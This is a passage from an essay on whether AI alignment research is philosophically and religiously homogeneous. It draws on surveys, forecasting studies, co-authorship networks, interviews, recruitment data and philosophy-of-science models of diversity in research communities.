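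Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the fourth premise of the case for AI risk, about gaining resources and resisting shutdown. About 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15 percent thought we can always switch AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

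Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, and safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs. Field's own experiment doesn't support the suggestion either. Respondents read a short, randomly chosen passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and the warnings had no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, though, and only 87 people reached that part.

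Field found that respondents' answers about AI welfare had little connection with their other beliefs. So people who disagree about whether a machine could have interests of its own may still agree about whether it is dangerous, as one would expect if the case for AI risk doesn't depend on a theory of mind.

### Forecasters who kept disagreeing

If scepticism came mainly from not knowing the arguments, a long discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in AI or other large risks. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting near-future events.

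The institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The two groups spent many hours reading and discussing one another's arguments, but neither moved much. The researchers concluded that missing information and misunderstanding explained little of the gap.

The researchers attributed the disagreement mainly to two other causes. One was that the sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive and change the world more slowly than the concerned group did. When the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer, at about 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

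The other cause was a difference in worldview, especially about the burden of proof. The concerned participants thought that creating something more intelligent than people should be presumed dangerous unless somebody shows otherwise, while the sceptics thought that a prediction as extreme as human extinction needs very strong evidence. An atheist could side with either group. A deep atheist like Yudkowsky would side with the concerned participants, but Tom, who trusts experiments and track records, would probably side with the sceptics.

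Background may matter too. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, from which this study grew, about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The meetups may have made people worried, or people who were already worried may have chosen to attend.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the tournament that had been resolved by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. This counts somewhat against anyone who is unworried because they expect slow progress, but it can't show who is right about extinction.

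### Who writes papers with whom?

Researchers' collaborations, like their opinions, can show whether a field is insular. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied who publishes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that both try to prevent harm from AI. They draw the line between the fields much as Silva did in the count of conference papers described earlier.

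They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that weren't really about either subject, leaving 6,442. Each paper got a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched.

A paper counted as pure safety only if it scored exactly 1, and as pure ethics only if it scored exactly 0. One that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. About 45 percent of the papers were pure safety, 46 percent were pure ethics and under 10 percent were mixed.

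Roytburg and Miller then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Only about half would have done so if people had paired up without regard to these labels. Their more detailed figures imply that about 47 percent of collaborations joined two safety authors, 36 percent joined two ethics authors and 17 percent joined one of each.

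The gap between the two fields may be smaller than it looks, however. In the same network, 51 percent of the authors were mixed, meaning their papers taken together matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages leave no room for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If the mixed authors were left out, the 83 percent figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

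Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding needs more caution. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, but the results are about authors. They found that 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most research networks have a few people who have written with nearly everyone, and chains between any two groups will tend to run through them.

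A different test gives better evidence of a divide. In the network, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random.

Even a complete record of co-authorship wouldn't show what researchers believe. They mostly write with their supervisors, students and colleagues, who tend to work on the same subject. If Ruth, the hypothetical theist, wrote an interpretability paper with Tom, the study would count it as collaboration within safety research, though they disagree about God, minds and ethics. If two atheist consequentialists wrote a paper together, and one studied jailbreaks while the other studied hiring discrimination, it would count as a link between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller say they measured social and institutional separation, and that the fields may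 influence each other even when their researchers don't co-author papers.

### The charge that alignment researchers are all alike

Some researchers on the ethics side think the divide exists because alignment researchers are too similar to one another. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report this charge in *Views on AI aren't binary* without endorsing it. The critics describe alignment researchers as mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, "neo-atheist/secular backgrounds". They argue that such people can't speak for humanity and will overlook harms that mostly affect minorities. Some critics add that the whole agenda comes from the TESCREAL ideologies.

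The surveys support much of the description, though their samples are imperfect. But secularism probably doesn't explain the divide. The ethics side also draws heavily on universities, where religious belief is less common than among the public, and there is little reason to think its members are much more religious than alignment researchers. Class, race and sex are more plausible causes, because people who have never suffered discrimination may more easily see it as a minor problem. Even if these differences explain the divide, critics would still have to show that alignment researchers have the wrong priorities.

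Alignment researchers have their own complaint, that the ethics side dismisses catastrophic risk with insults instead of arguments. 

Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the quarrel between alignment and AI ethics researchers to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. People who think this is likely consider the risk urgent, while those who think it nearly impossible consider it a distraction. The two sides also tend to differ in their values. Alignment work mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work prioritizes people who are already worst off.

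Two camps are too simple a picture, according to the paper. Security professionals, open-source developers, people who want to accelerate AI, and people in poorer countries have concerns that fit neither side. The political left and right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. The supposed opponents also often support the same regulations and share a belief that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough. Readers can't check every claim in the paper, because it withholds some references to protect individuals.

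Eight of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* called their own field too insular, and two of them regretted how it had treated AI ethics. Adam Gleave pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of alignment methods, whether a researcher works on alignment or AI ethics. Both groups also want independent audits and tests before release. Others among the eight wanted more contact with universities or social scientists. Hadfield thought that people trained in computing often treat "human values" as a fixed list that everyone accepts, whereas social scientists see norms as something people continually work out together.

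### A letter from company employees

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, far more than the companies employ to work on safety, by most counts. The broad search by Glass.ai described earlier found 373 safety staff at four leading companies. Even if the true number were twice as high and all of them had signed, more than 300 signers would have worked outside safety. Concern about AI has evidently spread well beyond the communities that founded alignment research.

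Readers can't tell from the letter what its signers think about God, minds or the far future. Some may have read Yudkowsky for years, and others may have become worried because of what they saw at work.

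## How do philosophical commitments affect who joins and who stays?

Ruth, the hypothetical theist, might be missing from alignment research for any of five reasons. She might never have heard of the subject. She might have heard the case for AI risk and rejected it. She might have accepted it but not wanted to work with the people who worry about it. Employers and funders might have turned her down. Or she might have joined and then left.

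Any of these would make the field more secular, and a survey of the people in it can't show which are responsible. It also can't rule out that Ruth joined, stayed and stopped believing in God. The cause matters to anyone who wants a more varied field, because advertising in new places helps if religious people haven't heard of alignment, but only leads to more rejections if interviewers are turning them down.

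### Who hears about alignment?

In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28.5 percent of respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. In his version, Harry tries to work out the laws of magic by experiment and tells Dumbledore that there is no afterlife. Scott Alexander's blog brought in another 16 percent and friends 11 percent. Among people who had found the community in the previous five years, the novel's share was lower, at 21.5 percent, but it was still the most common route.

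The novel's fans are probably more secular than the public, though a religious person can enjoy it too. Some routes into effective altruism have a similar slant. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, 136 people had first heard of the movement on a podcast, and half of them named the podcast of Sam Harris, who became famous for his books against religion. That is only about 3 percent of all respondents, but I doubt that a religious leader's podcast brought in as many.

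The funder Coefficient Giving has asked people closer to the field what shaped their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its grantmaking staff, reports the results of a 2023 survey of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists the influences that respondents put among their top four, without any prompting:

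| Influence | Share of 329 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |

Coefficient Giving chose the respondents and wanted to know whether its grants had worked, so the survey may overstate the influence of groups it funds. Even so, Yudkowsky matters less in the survey than on LessWrong. University groups can also reach students who would never look for his novel. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, got started because somebody handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university.

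There is fairly good evidence that some of the main ways people learn about alignment have had secular audiences. Nobody seems to have measured how many religious students hear about it.

### Raised by believers

About 60 percent of respondents to the 2023 census grew up in families they described as committed or lukewarm theists, but only 6 percent (33 people) were theists themselves. Even if all 33 came from theist families, nine out of ten respondents from such families were not theists.

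LessWrong may have turned some readers into atheists, but the census can't show this because it recorded people's family backgrounds and present beliefs, not what they believed when they arrived. Someone who gave up religion at 15 and found the novel at 17 would give the same answers as someone who gave up religion because of the Sequences. Many people who leave a religion do so young. "Lukewarm theist" also covers families that go to church only at Christmas, whose children may have had little belief to lose. Believers who arrived, disliked the site and left aren't in the census.

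The figures are evidence against the explanation that the forum is secular because its members come from secular homes. But they don't show how much is due to selection and how much to people changing their minds. Asking members what they believed in the month they found the site would help a good deal, although people's memories of their old beliefs are unreliable.

### Who is persuaded?

The best evidence about persuasion comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates described two arguments and asked whether they seemed valid. One was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such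 systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

Researchers were split on both arguments. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who responded to the first argument called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Thirty of the 55 who called it valid had never heard of AI alignment. People evidently don't need years on alignment forums before the argument makes sense to them, though some may have agreed out of politeness.

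The people who rejected the first argument commonly gave reasons like these:

- Engineers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Companies will test systems and fix them before release.
- Designers won't choose goals that cause the problem.
- People are badly aligned with one another too, and the world copes.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

They mostly objected to the second argument by saying that designers would avoid creating such incentives or that somebody would be supervising the machine. None of these objections is about souls, consciousness or God.

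A view about minds could matter more at an earlier step, when someone decides whether human-level AI will ever arrive. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concludes that people rarely worry about AI risk unless they expect human-level AI at some point. A substance dualist who thinks reasoning requires a soul won't expect it. But the researchers who thought it would never arrive most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. They said this before ChatGPT came out, and the reason has become much harder to defend since.

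Gates also found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a moderate correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). If scientists at the most prestigious institutions are also the most secular, as older surveys of American scientists suggest, this alone could make those who were persuaded more secular than those who weren't, even if nobody rejected the arguments for religious reasons. But Gates tested many correlations, and some will have come up by chance.

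Agreeing with the argument seldom led people to change careers. Gates asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already dismissed the arguments. Most of those who declined had different interests or felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. Those who were interested usually wanted a specific research question. Gates concluded that researchers need concrete projects close to their existing work, rather than "general philosophical ideas".

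This filter also favours people whose field is already near alignment, and it is hard to predict who will pass through it. Five or six months after the interview, 51 percent said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the 15 percent had expressed any interest in alignment research when Gates asked.

Gates warns in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* against treating researchers as future effective altruists, since some kinds of people are much more sympathetic to the arguments than others. It would be useful to know whether religious people are among the less sympathetic, but the published analysis has no breakdown by religion.

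*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offers weak, indirect evidence that religion is not the main obstacle to persuading people about AI risk. It draws on a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Researchers who had been undergraduates in North America thought a very bad outcome more likely than did those who had studied in Europe or Asia. Americans are on average more religious than Europeans, so one might expect the reverse if religion were the main obstacle. However, American universities have many foreign students, and these groups differ in many ways besides religion.

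Researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were also more worried, which could mean that thinking about it persuades people or that worried people think about it more. Asking people what changed their minds would be more direct. In a comment on the analysis that reported this pattern, someone offered to privately share the results of a 70-person survey on "what converted you". AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls that asked the American public which arguments for AI risk they find convincing. The pollsters ran four versions because the results were "very confusing".

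### Who wants to belong?

People often join the field because of the people around them. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving collected career stories from people whose work seemed especially valuable, and most of the stories mention friends. Adam joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, thought the people were "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there. Catherine argued about AI with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group until she became interested in the subject, and one of the group told her to apply for a summer fellowship. Max, who was helping to teach at a boot camp, expected to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed for six weeks. The visit led to an internship and then, through someone he met there, to a job.

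Nobody in these stories had to say anything about God to be invited. But people tend to invite those whose company they enjoy, and newcomers tend to come back if they enjoy the company too. The stories can't show how often this goes badly, because they are all about people who stayed.

In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, 61 percent of highly engaged effective altruists said that personal contact with others in the movement had been important for getting involved, compared with 27 percent of the less engaged. This is probably both because friends draw people in and because people who are already keen make more friends.

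For some religious people, the social life around LessWrong would be a bigger obstacle than any argument. An Orthodox Jew or a conservative Muslim could accept every premise of the case for AI risk and still not want to stay in the community. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 18 percent of respondents had been to a Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches that rationalists created as a holiday without God. About 17 percent preferred to have more than one romantic partner, and 16 percent had dated somebody they met through the community.

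In the same figures, about 82 percent had never attended a solstice and 60 percent had never been to a LessWrong meetup, so many people take part without going to either. An observant Jew who works at Google DeepMind may also never meet a rationalist outside work. I think some believers probably stay away because they feel they don't belong, but the evidence is anecdotal, and no study compares believers and atheists who attended the same events.

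### What supervisors approve of

People already doing research face a related pressure. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why so few researchers in AI safety and ethics run studies with human participants, such as interviews or experiments on how people use chatbots. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a conference that brings the two fields together.

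Their participants agreed that such studies were valuable but did fewer of them than they would have liked. Lack of time and money explains much of the shortfall. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), researchers rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of money at 2.3. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under a thousand dollars, while another had abandoned a study with people that would have cost $300,000.

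Some supervisors discouraged the work. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and reach human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group wanted her colleagues to accept her as a theorist, so she avoided human studies, which she feared they would see as women's work.

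Technical researchers rated human studies as less useful than researchers with a social-science bent did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. This is evidence about the part of a worldview that concerns how to form beliefs. A student may come to respect what a supervisor respects, or may leave for a department that fits them better, and either outcome makes the group more uniform.

The effect may be rare. On average, participants rated damage to their careers at only 0.93 out of 4. The interviewees had also volunteered, so they probably cared about human studies more than most. Bo and colleagues didn't ask about religion or collect detailed information about politics, and a supervisor who distrusts interviews might have no opinion about a student's faith.

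### Whom employers and funders choose

Organisations in the field look for commitment to its purpose, at least for some jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that "dedication to the cause is critical" for people who want to recruit and train others, because commitment makes it easier to inspire people. MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, has described its ideal applicant as having research experience, some knowledge of the field and a strong motivation to work on AI safety. Anthropic has asked applicants why they want to work there and told them it values the answer highly.

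Some recruiters ask for very little. *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing…* invites people to join a list that its organisers pass to safety organisations that are hiring. They must give only a name, an email address and a CV or LinkedIn page. But people now join through 80,000 Hours' website, so most of them have presumably found 80,000 Hours first. The organisers share the list only with people they think are making "positive contributions to the field".

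Ruth is committed to reducing AI risk, so these criteria needn't exclude her, but the way she explains her commitment could hurt her chances. She might write that God has entrusted the world to human care, while another applicant writes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value. An interviewer who has often read the second answer may take it as a sign of careful thought and find the first one odd. Or the interviewer may welcome a new perspective, which Forethought, for example, says it wants.

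The evidence on this route is weak because published criteria can't show which reaction is more common, but an experiment could. Michael Wallace, Bradley Wright and Allen Hyde sent made-up CVs to employers in the American South and varied whether the applicant had belonged to a religious student group. In 2014 they reported that applicants who mentioned a religion were 26 percent less likely to get a reply. Muslims and atheists did especially badly. The same design would be hard to use in alignment because there are few employers and many would look up an applicant's papers. A funder could instead ask assessors to score real applications, with a mention of a church or a mosque added to half of them at random.

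### Who leaves?

Rethink Priorities has published the only figures on departures that I take seriously. It checked which people from its 2022 survey of effective altruists took part again in 2024.

| Politics in 2022 | People in 2022 | Not found in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1,013 | 77% |
| Centre left | 1,083 | 73% |
| Centre | 210 | 74% |
| Centre right | 61 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 83% |
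| Libertarian | 152 | 72% |

People on the right and centre right were more likely to disappear, but the difference was only about eight people. Of the 79 in that group, 67 disappeared, compared with about 59 if they had disappeared at the same rate as people on the left and centre left.

People can also stop answering a survey without leaving the movement. About three quarters of all respondents stopped, including people who had changed their email address or didn't want to fill out another questionnaire. Libertarians, who also differ from the left-leaning majority, were the most likely to return. Leftists stopped responding at nearly the same rate as centrists, although one commenter had guessed that leftists were quitting over the movement's scandals.

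The figures are about politics and effective altruism, so they are only indirect evidence about religion and alignment. Rethink Priorities didn't ask about religion in 2024, so it can't repeat the comparison for believers. It is unknown whether religious alignment researchers leave more often than others.

### How large is the barrier?

One can estimate the combined effect of all five routes by comparing the field with the people it might have recruited. If *s* is the share of theists in the field and *p* is their share in the pool of possible recruits, then

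relative entry rate = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)].

A result of 1 means theists in the pool are as likely as anyone else to end up in the field, and 0.5 means they are half as likely. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the share of theists among alignment researchers. Suppose it is 6 percent, as it was among LessWrong readers in 2023.

If the pool is a fairly religious general public, with 65 percent theists, the entry rate for theists is about 0.03 times the rate for non-theists, so an average non-theist would be about 29 times as likely to enter as an average theist. If the pool is scientists and engineers, and 30 percent of them are theists, the ratio is about 0.15. For example, out of 300 theists and 700 others, 3 theists and 47 others might join. That is 1 percent of the theists and 6.7 percent of the others, about a sevenfold difference.

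So the choice of pool changes the apparent barrier more than fourfold, even though the people in the field are the same. If the pool is LessWrong's own readers, 6 percent of whom are theists, the rate is 1 and the apparent barrier disappears. An organisation that recruits only from the forum could then truthfully report that it treats believers and atheists alike, because whatever kept believers away did so before anyone applied.

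The formula also assumes that people don't change their minds after they join. Suppose 12 percent of recruits were theists and half of them later lost their faith. About 6 percent of the field would still be theists, but the true entry rate from a pool of scientists would be about 0.32, roughly twice what the formula gives. Anyone who quotes a single number for how hard it is for religious people to get into alignment should say which pool they mean and how many recruits they assume lose their faith.

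### Have the laboratories opened other routes?

LessWrong, the oldest route into the field, has become less important, at least for effective altruists. In 2014, 39 percent of respondents to the effective altruism survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2024 that share was below 10 percent, while the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours had grown from under 5 percent to 16 percent.

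The field has also grown far beyond its first members, and 80,000 Hours attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting. Companies that need machine-learning engineers can hire people who have never read Yudkowsky. These candidates resemble the scientists in the calculation above more than they resemble LessWrong users, so company hiring has probably made it easier for believers to come across the work.

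It has done less to replace personal contacts. The share of effective altruists who call such contacts important for getting involved rose from about 30 percent in 2020 to 45 percent in 2024. The laboratories also hire people who came in by the older routes. Counting Gabe, another person in the grantmaker's stories, as a company recruit would miss most of how he got there. He received a copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* when he started at Harvard, joined a handful of students who met in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, later ran the university's AI safety club, and then went to OpenAI.

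Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to training programmes, university groups and events, which bring people into the field through personal contact. It is hard to say whether the people who join this way are as secular as LessWrong's members, because a campus club open to anyone may attract a very different crowd from a forum whose members found it through a novel.

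### A study that would separate the routes

Researchers could follow people who haven't yet heard of alignment. For example, they might recruit 5,000 students starting doctorates in computer science and ask them about God, the mind, ethics and politics before mentioning AI risk. Each year they would ask who had heard the case for AI risk, who accepted it, who had met people in the field and liked them, who had applied for jobs or grants, who had got them, and who had left. They would also repeat the questions about God to see who had changed their minds.

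Even this study might be too small to show much about the final steps. If 30 percent of the students were theists, 2 percent of the non-theists went into alignment, and theists were 0.15 times as likely to do so, the study would end up with about 70 non-theist alignment researchers and four or five theists, too few theists to learn much about why people leave. But thousands of students would have heard the arguments, so the study could show quite precisely whether theists find them less convincing.

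A training programme could study the hiring step sooner and for much less money. It could ask every applicant about their beliefs after making its decisions, keep the answers from the selectors, and compare the people it accepted with equally qualified people it rejected.

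## Does a shared worldview help or harm a research field?

Even if such a study showed that believers find it harder to get into alignment research, it wouldn't show that this makes the research worse. People who agree on a lot may work faster together, or they may all make the same mistake without noticing. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 1960s, and effective altruists have debated their own version since at least 2020.

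### Common premises

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, made the best-known case for agreement in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought that scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they take certain theories, methods and model solutions for granted and use them to solve puzzles. Because they agree on what a solution looks like, they can tell when somebody has found one. Kuhn contrasted this with the study of light before Newton, when rival schools disagreed about what light was. Each author therefore had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and spent much of the effort arguing with the other schools.

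Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it hasn't yet reached what Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers share basic assumptions. They have practical reasons to want that agreement. A team that spends every Monday debating whether machines can have goals has less time for other work, and it may have to restart the debate whenever somebody new joins.

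But scientists may need to agree on much less than Kuhn's account suggests. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that modern science depends on one "iron rule", that scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests. They may argue only from such evidence in their official publications, but privately they can believe anything and be inspired by anything, as Newton was by alchemy and theology.

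One of Strevens's examples is Arthur Eddington, a Quaker and pacifist who helped test Einstein's theory of gravity during the solar eclipse of 1919. Eddington set aside a batch of photographs that favoured Newton, perhaps partly because he hoped a British confirmation of a German theory would help reconcile the two countries. But he and his colleagues published their measurements, so other scientists could dispute the choice and check the result at later eclipses, whether or not they shared his religion or politics.

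Much alignment research already works this way, including the search for a language model's hidden objective. Strevens's rule helps less with claims about machines far more capable than people, because nobody can test those claims until such machines exist. When experiments can't settle a question, people fall back on other convictions, such as views on who should bear the burden of proof. Shared premises would therefore save the most argument on questions nobody can test, but a shared mistake could also last longest there.

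### Trusting a recruit

Alignment groups may reasonably want recruits who care about the same things they do, for a reason that doesn't apply to botanists. A recruit who learns from them how language models work could use that knowledge to build more powerful ones, and one who hears about a dangerous discovery could publish it.

That is an argument for shared aims, and people with the same aims can have very different worldviews. Ruth, the hypothetical theist, wants to prevent human extinction as much as any atheist in the field. An atheist who thinks minds are computations and cares about the far future might want machines to replace people as soon as possible. MIRI and Anthropic also have different plans despite their shared reading.

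A shared worldview can also make people too trusting. Sam Bankman-Fried talked fluently about expected value and doing the most good, and effective altruists put him on their podcasts and took his money. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Swindlers have long exploited churches in the same way, because it is easier to learn how a community talks than to earn its trust over several years. A recruiter worried about secrets would learn more from a candidate's former colleagues than from the candidate's philosophy.

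In practice, people tend to blur the distinction between aims and worldview. Effective altruists call people "value-aligned" when they seem to share the movement's goals. According to *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a critique from within the movement, the term often means accepting a set of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely means only being dedicated to doing good. One effective altruist recalled on the movement's forum that, for some people, the term once meant really wanting to work out how to do good but came to include thinking that human extinction is the most important problem.

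### Critics with different assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino gives the main argument that science needs people who disagree about more than the results. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she points out that scientists need background assumptions to connect data to the theory they support. Archaeologists who find chipped stones near ancient human remains might take them as evidence that men hunted animals and that hunting drove human evolution. Others might take the same stones as tools that women used to dig up and prepare plants. If everyone in the department assumes that hunting drove human evolution, nobody will notice that the stones alone don't show it.

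Longino concludes that scientists become more objective by criticising one another from different starting points. She thinks a community also needs places to publish criticism, members who change their minds in response to it, some shared standards to judge it by, and roughly equal intellectual authority, so that people don't win arguments through power. If a company invited a rabbi to criticise its chatbot and then ignored his criticism, it would get little of the benefit of his different starting point.

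Her argument bears on the idea that researchers can use an assumption without believing it. A secular engineer can test a chatbot by pretending to be a Muslim who wants advice on buying a house. But she has to think of the test first, and she may accept a poor answer because she doesn't know what a good one looks like. Pretended disagreement may also be less useful than real disagreement. In an experiment reported by Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues in 2001, people came up with more original ideas when a group member really disagreed with them than when one only played devil's advocate.

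### Dividing the work

Scientists can also benefit from disagreeing about which approach to try. Kuhn argued in a later essay that if all scientists judged theories in exactly the same way, they would all switch to a new theory at once or all ignore it, and either could be disastrous. Philip Kitcher modeled this idea mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

Suppose ten teams are trying to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can succeed. Everyone agrees that approach A has a 60 percent chance of being the right one and approach B a 40 percent chance. Each team that works on the right approach has a 30 percent chance of solving the problem. If *a* teams choose A and *b* teams choose B, then

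chance of a solution = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^*a*) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7^*b*).

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 77% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |
| 0 | 10 | 39% |

If each team picks the approach that is more likely to be right, all ten choose A, and their combined chance of success is only 58 percent. Splitting up raises that chance to 83 percent, but four teams then have to work on an approach they think is less likely to be right.

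Kitcher argued that selfish scientists may split between A and B without being told to. Suppose all the credit goes to whichever team solves the problem first. With ten teams on A, each has about a 6 percent chance of getting the credit. The first team to switch to B would have a 12 percent chance, because it would have no competitors there. Teams that care only about credit would keep switching until seven were on A and three on B, which is close to the best split.

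Effective altruists can get a similar result from better motives, because they try to consider how much difference one more person would make. A tenth team on A would raise the overall chance of success by less than one percentage point, while the same team on B would raise it by 12 points. So ten teams with identical worldviews can still divide the work sensibly.

A shared worldview does its harm earlier, when people estimate how likely B is to work. If all ten teams gave B less than about a 4 percent chance, even the most public-spirited of them would see no reason to leave A. In Kitcher's model, a field needs an outsider when its members underrate an approach so badly that none of them will try it.

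### Agreeing too early

A field can also give up a good approach because of bad luck. In 1954 the American doctor E. D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, because he had used the wrong stain. Researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacteria, and Marshall swallowed some to show that they could make him ill. The two won a Nobel prize in 2005.

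*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) uses this history to introduce a computer model. Each simulated scientist has an opinion about how well two treatments work, gives patients the one that seems better, and then updates her opinion based on her own results and those of any colleagues she is in touch with. If all the scientists stop using a treatment, they learn nothing more about it.

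Suppose an old treatment is known to help 50 percent of patients, and a new one helps 60 percent, but nobody knows that yet. Two laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients. It helps three in one laboratory and six in the other. If the laboratories share their results, they see nine successes in 20, or 45 percent, so both go back to the old treatment and never learn that the new one is better. If they don't share results, the laboratory with six successes keeps using the new treatment and will probably discover in time that it is better. Bad luck like this is fairly common, since a treatment that helps 60 percent of patients will help four or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

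Zollman's earlier paper, *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), found that scientists who know less about one another's results can be more reliable as a group, though they take longer to agree. The later paper adds that stubbornness has a similar effect, because scientists with strong initial opinions keep testing a treatment after a few bad results. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly informed about one another's results may never agree. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for both treatments to get a fair trial and then ends.

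These models are too simple to show how much researchers in a real field should communicate. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulations with different parameter values and found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mostly when the problem is hard to learn about. The general benefit of temporary disagreement held up much better. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used a different kind of model and also found that diversity helps only if the problem is difficult enough.

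Alignment is presumably difficult, but it may also be urgent. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps scientists exploring different options can also delay their settling on a good one. If companies will build extremely powerful AI within a few years, researchers could explore every approach fairly and still reach the right answer too late.

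### Diversity and ability

People who argue for varied groups often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They illustrated it with a simulation in which problem-solvers look for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each problem-solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12. A problem-solver with steps of 3, 7 and 10 looks three places ahead and moves there if the number is higher, then tries seven and then ten, repeating the cycle until no step leads to a higher number. The next member starts from that point, and the group stops when no member can find a higher number.

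Hong and Page compared the ten problem-solvers who did best on their own with ten chosen at random. The random group did slightly better, averaging about 94.5 out of 100 against 92.6. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

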